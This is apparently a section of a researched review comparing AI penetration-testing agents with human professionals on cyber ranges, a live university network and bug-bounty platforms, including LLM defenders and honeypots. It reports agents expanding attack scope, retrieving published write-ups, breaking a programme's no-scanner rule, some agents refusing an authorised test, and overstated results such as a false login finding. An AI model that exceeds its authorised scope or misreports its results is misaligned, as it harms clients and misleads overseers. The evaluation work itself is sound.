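GPT-5 came third of the four models on Cybench and first on the ranges, but it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 there by only one range, or 10 percentage points. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence that Jeopardy scores don't predict range scores. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that results on current benchmarks carry over to professional work.

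### The Last Ones, and limits on time

AISI's much longer test, "The Last Ones", divides an attack on a simulated company network into 32 steps. AISI has reported the average number of steps that models completed, and in 2026 it reported runs in which a model completed the whole attack.

The two measures give different information, because an average of 16 steps could mean either that every run stopped halfway or that half the runs finished and the others failed immediately. The model never takes over the network in the first case, but in the second it does so half the time, and anyone who can run it several times will probably succeed.

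Completing such a long chain is also strong evidence of reliability. If the 32 steps were independent and the agent had one attempt at each, it would need a 98% success rate per step to finish half its runs. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3%. Agents that finish more often than that either make very few mistakes or, more likely, notice their mistakes and recover.

Time limits can matter as much as the complexity of the network. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an attacking agent on three kinds of range:

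| Range | Time limit | Result without defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box Pro Labs, two networks of practice machines | None, though about 8 hours was the guideline | All 5 flags on one; 52% of 27 flags on the other |
| MHBench, eight open-source simulated networks | 60 minutes | 67 of 164 flags (41%) |
| Private exercises from the company CYBER RANGES | None | Full control of the domain in every exercise |

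The researchers describe the three kinds of range as increasingly realistic, with the private exercises the most realistic. The agent did worst on MHBench, so greater realism did not always make a range harder. MHBench was the only one with a strict time limit, and the agent solved all of its small and medium-sized networks, so it may have run out of time on the large ones. The measures also differ, since the private exercises have no flags and are scored by the number of computers taken over.

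Researchers could test the effect of a time limit by running the agent on the same network with limits of 60 minutes and eight hours. If the score rises a lot, the shorter test was mainly measuring speed. To measure how difficult the network's flaws are, they could give the agent each one on a separate computer. An agent that exploits every flaw separately but fails on the network has a problem with searching, planning or memory. If it can't exploit the flaws even separately, its failure on the network is weak evidence of how well it handles several computers.

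### Adding a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeated some of the attacks with a language model defending the network. They tried three arrangements on MHBench: one agent at an important point in the network, one agent on each computer, and a single agent with full administrator rights over all the computers. The defenders could fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

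On two networks, one with six computers and the other with 30, the attacker captured every flag when nobody was defending and none against the most effective defence. In a private military exercise, defence reduced the number of computers it took over from all 16 to none. In a private company exercise, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its previous speed and reduced the number of computers it took over by 45%, apparently from 11 of 13 to six.

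These effects are much larger than those of most changes of model or scaffold, so success against an undefended range is weak evidence that an agent could attack a well-defended company. However, the defenders had unusual advantages. A company's security staff can't normally change the settings of every computer within minutes, because doing so might stop employees from working. A defender that repairs the flaws in a range may also make the exercise unsolvable, in which case a score of zero wouldn't show that the attacker was bad at avoiding detection.

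The choice of defending model mattered more in some exercises than in others. On MHBench, alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics, protected as many flags as Claude Opus 4.6 in two of the arrangements. In the company exercise, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude but failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 computers, the same number as with no defence. In the military exercise, alias2-mini did as well as Claude, but protections already in the network helped it.

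Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that agents expanded the scope of their attacks and retrieved write-ups. Write-ups are less likely to explain the results on the private exercises, which have never been published. Expanding the scope is a problem on any range, since a tester who did so in a client's network would break the agreement. Two companies with something to gain took part in the research. Alias Robotics develops the attacking agent and one of the defending models, and CYBER RANGES sells exercises, so an independent replication would be valuable.

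In CAIBench's version of an attack-defence contest, each team had one attacking and one defending agent and 20 minutes to play on ten machines. GPT-5 beat alias1 on four machines, lost on two and drew on four. Such results show which side did better, but not how much of the target an attacker could have taken over, because a weak attacker can win against a weak defender.

Defenders can also mislead attackers with honeypots, which are decoys that look vulnerable and waste an intruder's time or reveal the intruder's presence. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out three experiments with honeypots. The first tests them against Claude Opus 4.8 on the 40 CVE-Bench tasks that the researchers used to design the defence. The second keeps the tasks but changes the attacker to ARTEX, an agent that criminals were using in real intrusions within weeks of its release. The third uses ARTEX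 on 20 new tasks. If the honeypots work only in the first experiment, the researchers will know that they fitted the defence too closely to one attacker or one set of tasks.

### What ranges still leave out

Few ranges have realistic users. Deng and colleagues consider GOAD the closest of the current benchmarks to a real company network, but note that it leaves out time pressure and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). An attack is easier without time pressure but harder without social engineering, so nobody can say in general whether a range score is too high or too low.

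Range exercises are also short. Human testers may work on a network for weeks, comparing what they learn on different days and waiting for a good opportunity. PentestGPT v2 keeps its findings only within a single run of a few hours, and Deng and colleagues say it cannot continue from one session to the next. A longer exercise would test the ability to continue across sessions, but would allow even fewer runs.

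Most ranges score an agent on the flags or computers it captures, without measuring the damage it does. CAIBench's attack-defence games check every 60 seconds whether each service is still working and deduct points if it isn't. A range could similarly deduct points when the attacker breaks a service, which would make its score more useful to a client whose employees need the servers to keep running.

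## Tests on live systems

Working networks, unlike contests and cyber ranges, have no planted flags or flaws, so researchers who test agents there don't know how much there is to find. A mistake can also disrupt other people's work. Despite these problems, Lin and colleagues compared agents with professionals on the computer science networks of a large university, in a study first published in December 2025. Most of the other evidence from live systems comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws.

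### The university test

The target was about 8,000 computers and other devices in 12 subnets (sections of a network). Seven subnets were open to the internet, and five were reachable only through the university's private connection. Most of the devices ran Linux or similar systems, and few ran Windows. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions, so the test resembled an assumed breach. The university already scanned for known flaws every month and had deadlines for fixing them.

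Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each for about ten hours' work over up to four days. The researchers asked them to work as they would in a penetration test or bug bounty, focus on what would help a client most, and avoid destructive actions.

ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, has a supervising agent that keeps a task list and starts sub-agents with instructions written for each job. Before ARTEMIS submits a finding, another component checks that it is in scope and not a duplicate, then tries to reproduce it. ARTEMIS also divides its work into sessions and summarises each one before starting the next, so it can run for much longer than most agents.

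One configuration used GPT-5 throughout. The mixed configuration used five different models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. A researcher watched each agent and could stop it at any time, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went outside the scope of the test.

The researchers also tried several existing agents. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance, so these three found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA but never refused, so the refusals depended on the scaffold and its instructions as well as the model.

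### Points for difficulty and severity

Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity, and a participant's total was the sum over all findings. Complexity combines two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how hard the flaw is to detect and one for how hard it is to exploit:

- If the participant exploited the flaw, complexity = detection + exploitation.
- If the participant only confirmed that the flaw was there, complexity = detection − 0.2 × exploitation.

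The severity weights are 8 points for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Suppose an outdated program has a medium-severity flaw that is easy to detect (2) but hard to exploit (8). A tester who exploits it gets 2 + 8 + 3 = 13 points, while one who only confirms it gets 2 − 1.6 + 3 = 3.4.

Penetration testers normally favour flaws that are easy to exploit, but Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficulty. The resulting scores can look odd to a client. ARTEMIS earned ten points for reaching the settings of a smart lighting controller, a low-severity finding. Professionals also earned ten for finding a critical flaw that let anyone take remote control of Windows computers, because exploiting it took almost no skill. In the published instructions, the researchers asked participants to think of the client's benefit but did not mention points for difficulty.

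### Second place among the professionals

The table shows the three best professionals, the lowest-scoring one and all the agents that found anything.

| Participant | Findings | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
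| Third professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed configuration of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone, so its rank doesn't depend on the unusual formula, though the top professional would have dropped to fourth. ARTEMIS's lead may be smaller than the table shows, because the paper's list of findings gives the third professional 72 severity points instead of 64, for a total of 93.8, only 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS.

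With GPT-5 alone, ARTEMIS beat five professionals, one of them by 0.2 points.

Together, the professionals found 49 different flaws. Most of them found the same two, but each of the other flaws usually appeared in only one or two people's reports. Nobody reported more than 13, so a client who hired any one of these testers, or ARTEMIS, would have missed most of the 49.

### False findings and missed flaws

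The professionals submitted 71 findings, including one false finding and one duplicate. The two ARTEMIS configurations submitted 22, including six false findings and one duplicate. ARTEMIS had a false-finding rate of 27%, compared with about 1% for the professionals, even though it had tried to reproduce its findings before submitting them.

In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received "200 OK", the standard code for a successful web request, and therefore reported that it had logged in. The server had sent it back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen that immediately, and in a CTF, the missing flag would have shown that the attack had failed.

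A live test can measure false findings, but not how many flaws the agents and the professionals all missed. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) measured missed flaws on three deliberately vulnerable applications, in which security researchers listed 108 flaws. One application was an XBOW challenge with 20 listed flaws, so an agent could capture its flag and still leave most of those flaws unreported.

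A language model compares each of the agent's findings with the list, and the scoring program credits each listed flaw only once. An agent that describes the same flaw three times gets one success and two duplicates. On 50 findings that people had already judged, the chosen model made about one mistake per run. Experts still have to review findings that match nothing on the list, because a real flaw they had overlooked would otherwise be scored as a false finding.

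Every system that Conde and colleagues tested missed many flaws in a single run. Combining three runs nearly doubled the share of flaws that the scaffold Strix found with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its findings remained fairly accurate. With the same model, the scaffold PentAGI accumulated so many false findings that its combined result scored worse than its average single run on a measure that weights accuracy above completeness. A company that repeats its tests every month would need to know this, but a pass@3 score based on flags wouldn't show it. Most of the researchers work for the security company Ethiack, though they tested other developers' systems.

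### Browsers, parallel work and cost

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and couldn't operate a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that gave them remote control of a Windows computer through a web page. ARTEMIS missed it, and instead looked up known flaws in the remote-control software and reported some minor misconfigurations.

Using text commands helped ARTEMIS on an old server whose encryption modern browsers reject. The professionals gave up when their browsers wouldn't load the server's page, but both ARTEMIS configurations connected with a command-line tool and got in.

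Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS with GPT-5 could find four flaws that it had missed. They gave it five levels of hint for each, down to the computer's address alone. It found every flaw at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts. The researchers conclude that its main difficulty is recognising flaws, not exploiting them. Luck probably mattered too, since it found the remote-control flaw with a medium hint and with the address alone, but not with the strongest hint. (The paper's text says that it succeeded with medium and high hints, which conflicts with the table of results.)

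ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and just under three on average. When a scan revealed something interesting, ARTEMIS could investigate immediately while its other work continued. One professional noticed a vulnerable directory server but never returned to it. But the best professionals tended to use a successful break-in to get further, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported its break-ins and moved on.

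ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost $18.21 an hour and beat half the professionals. The mixed configuration came second overall and beat nine of them, but it cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that the researchers use for a professional. Security Boulevard's headline, *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025), combines the GPT-5 configuration's cost with the mixed configuration's result.

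If spending was steady, the GPT-5 configuration cost about $30 per valid finding over the ten hours, and the mixed configuration cost about $66. Neither figure includes pay for the people who watched the agents and checked their findings. The $60 figure is based on an average American salary, so it also excludes what a testing firm would add to its bill.

### Time, defenders and a network nobody can test again

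Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten hours is short, because most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The study can't show whether a longer test would favour people, who can build on what they learn about a network, or agents, which can keep several investigations going at once. The top professional had also done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start, which may have put ARTEMIS at a disadvantage in that comparison.

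The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS therefore didn't have to avoid detection, and its score is weak evidence of how well it would do in red-teaming. The university also managed logins with a Linux-based system, so the results may not carry over to companies that rely on Active Directory.

Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for useful statistical tests. Each agent configuration had one scored run on one network, and the models date from 2025. The university fixed the flaws before publication, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, but the researchers plan to build copies of the environment that other teams could use.

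### CTF scores beside live scores

Three of the systems have scores on both the university network and Cybench, the set of 40 CTF challenges. Lin and colleagues ran the GPT-5 tests on Cybench themselves and took the Claude Sonnet 4 result from the benchmark's leaderboard.

| System | Cybench | University network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 points |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 points |
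| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 points |

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent did almost equally well on Cybench, where their percentages are consistent with 18 and 17 solved challenges out of 37. But on the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points as CyAgent.

A likely reason is that ARTEMIS mainly improves planning and organisation over a long task, without adding to the model's knowledge of hacking. Lin and colleagues didn't expect this to help much on challenges with a single target. CyAgent stopped working on the university network in under two hours, leaving most of its time unused. Stopping early hurts an agent's results much less on a short CTF challenge.

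With CyAgent, GPT-5 scored 11 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but 4.2 points lower on the live network. Both models had four valid findings on the network, and one critical finding is worth more than 4.2 points, so another run could easily reverse the order.

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.5. Three of the six possible orderings of three systems give a correlation at least that high, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this well half the time. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work for three systems because it requires dividing by zero. The systems also aren't independent, since two use the same model and two use the same scaffold.

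Even 20 independent systems would give only a rough estimate. A measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. Twenty runs at the price of ARTEMIS with GPT-5 would cost around $6,000. That is affordable, but finding an organisation that would allow the runs, and people to watch every one, would probably be harder.

Jones (2025), a co-author of the study, argues in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that benchmarks such as Cybench lack the depth and complexity of real environments. The three scores fit that view, but they are more useful as a counterexample than as a measurement. With GPT-5, the live score ranged from zero for MAPTA and Incalmo to 53.2 for ARTEMIS, so predicting a live result requires knowing the scaffold as well as the model.

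### Bug bounties and XBOW

Bug bounties cover far more systems than one university network. The targets are real, and the company that owns them decides whether each report is valid. But a penetration tester has to examine all the agreed systems, even unpromising ones, and describe the results to the client. A bounty hunter can choose among thousands of websites, abandon the difficult ones and report a single flaw, and nobody counts the websites where the hunter found nothing.

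The best-known example is XBOW's agent, which reached the top of the US reputation leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that hosts many companies' bounty programmes. XBOW gives its account in a June 2025 post, *The Road to Top 1*, and HackerOne's *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* confirms the ranking.

XBOW first tested its agent on CTF challenges, then on open-source programs and finally on bounty programmes. It wrote software to choose promising websites, using signs such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages. One programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners. An agent can therefore break a client's rules even when it attacks only permitted computers.

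XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Its post gives the status of 1,044:

| Status | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |

XBOW claims that the bug bounty programmes confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. The programmes had accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had decided on, or 49%. The share rises to 72% if the duplicates also described real flaws. XBOW says that many of the reports marked "informative" concerned types of flaw that a programme's rules excluded.

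The small number of resolved reports isn't strong evidence against XBOW, because companies can take a long time to fix valid flaws. HackerOne (2026) reports that the number of valid reports still open rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026.

XBOW's staff checked every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools, so the 49% describes the agent and its human reviewers combined. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, the company's founder, Oege de Moor, says XBOW's false-positive rate is between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the findings that staff rejected.

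To reduce false findings, XBOW uses "validators", which do much the same job as the flag in a CTF. For cross-site scripting, a browser visits the page and checks whether the injected code runs. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt thinks people shouldn't trust a language model's claim to have found a flaw, and he recommends checks that don't use AI. However, XBOW's post says that some of its validators do use a language model.

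Automatic checks work best for flaws with an obvious technical effect, and bounty agents have mostly found flaws of that kind. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* counts more than 1,100 reports from autonomous agents in one reporting period and says 78% of the valid ones concerned cross-site scripting. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) puts the number of valid reports at 560, or 49% of the total. If the reporting period overlaps with XBOW's campaign, XBOW may have submitted most of these reports, so the totals are weak evidence about agents in general.

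HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, told CyberScoop that such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact. He said they struggle to find loopholes in a company's workflow because doing so requires understanding what the application is for. Bouchari and colleagues' agents had the same difficulty with business logic on CTF challenges, so the CTF and live evidence agree on this point.

De Moor disputes the criticism that XBOW finds only simple flaws. XBOW says that over 90 days, bounty programmes rated 296 of its 885 classified reports as high or critical. But 885 is more than twice the number of reports the programmes had accepted, so many of the 885 must have been duplicates, rejected or still under review. De Moor acknowledged that the agent had earned less in bounties than it cost to run.

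### Bounty reports in 2026

Newer bounty figures are harder to use as evidence about agents because so many human hunters now use AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a bounty programme for WordPress, the website software. The share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026. These figures count any use of AI, so they don't show how many flaws an agent found alone.

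According to HackerOne's announcement on Business Wire, it received 76% more submissions than a year earlier, with a record in March 2026. It confirmed about 25% of the findings as exploitable, a share that had held steady as submissions grew. XBOW's 49% acceptance rate was not necessarily better than average, because "exploitable" may be a stricter standard than "accepted" and XBOW's staff had already removed some findings.

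More reports also mean more checking. *Agents vs. agents*, by the software company Elastic, says that the company's bounty programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. It blames language models for making reports so easy to produce. Elastic has built an agent to assess the reports, which agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. At that rate, it would disagree with people on about 200 of the 1,390 reports.

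*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined 9,942 published HackerOne reports and found that GPT-5 and the other models it tested recognised valid reports well but often accepted invalid ones. The study also suggests that human reviewers' decisions may depend partly on their own perception and the reporter's reputation. An agent whose account already ranks highly might therefore get more reports accepted than an unknown hunter who submits the same findings.
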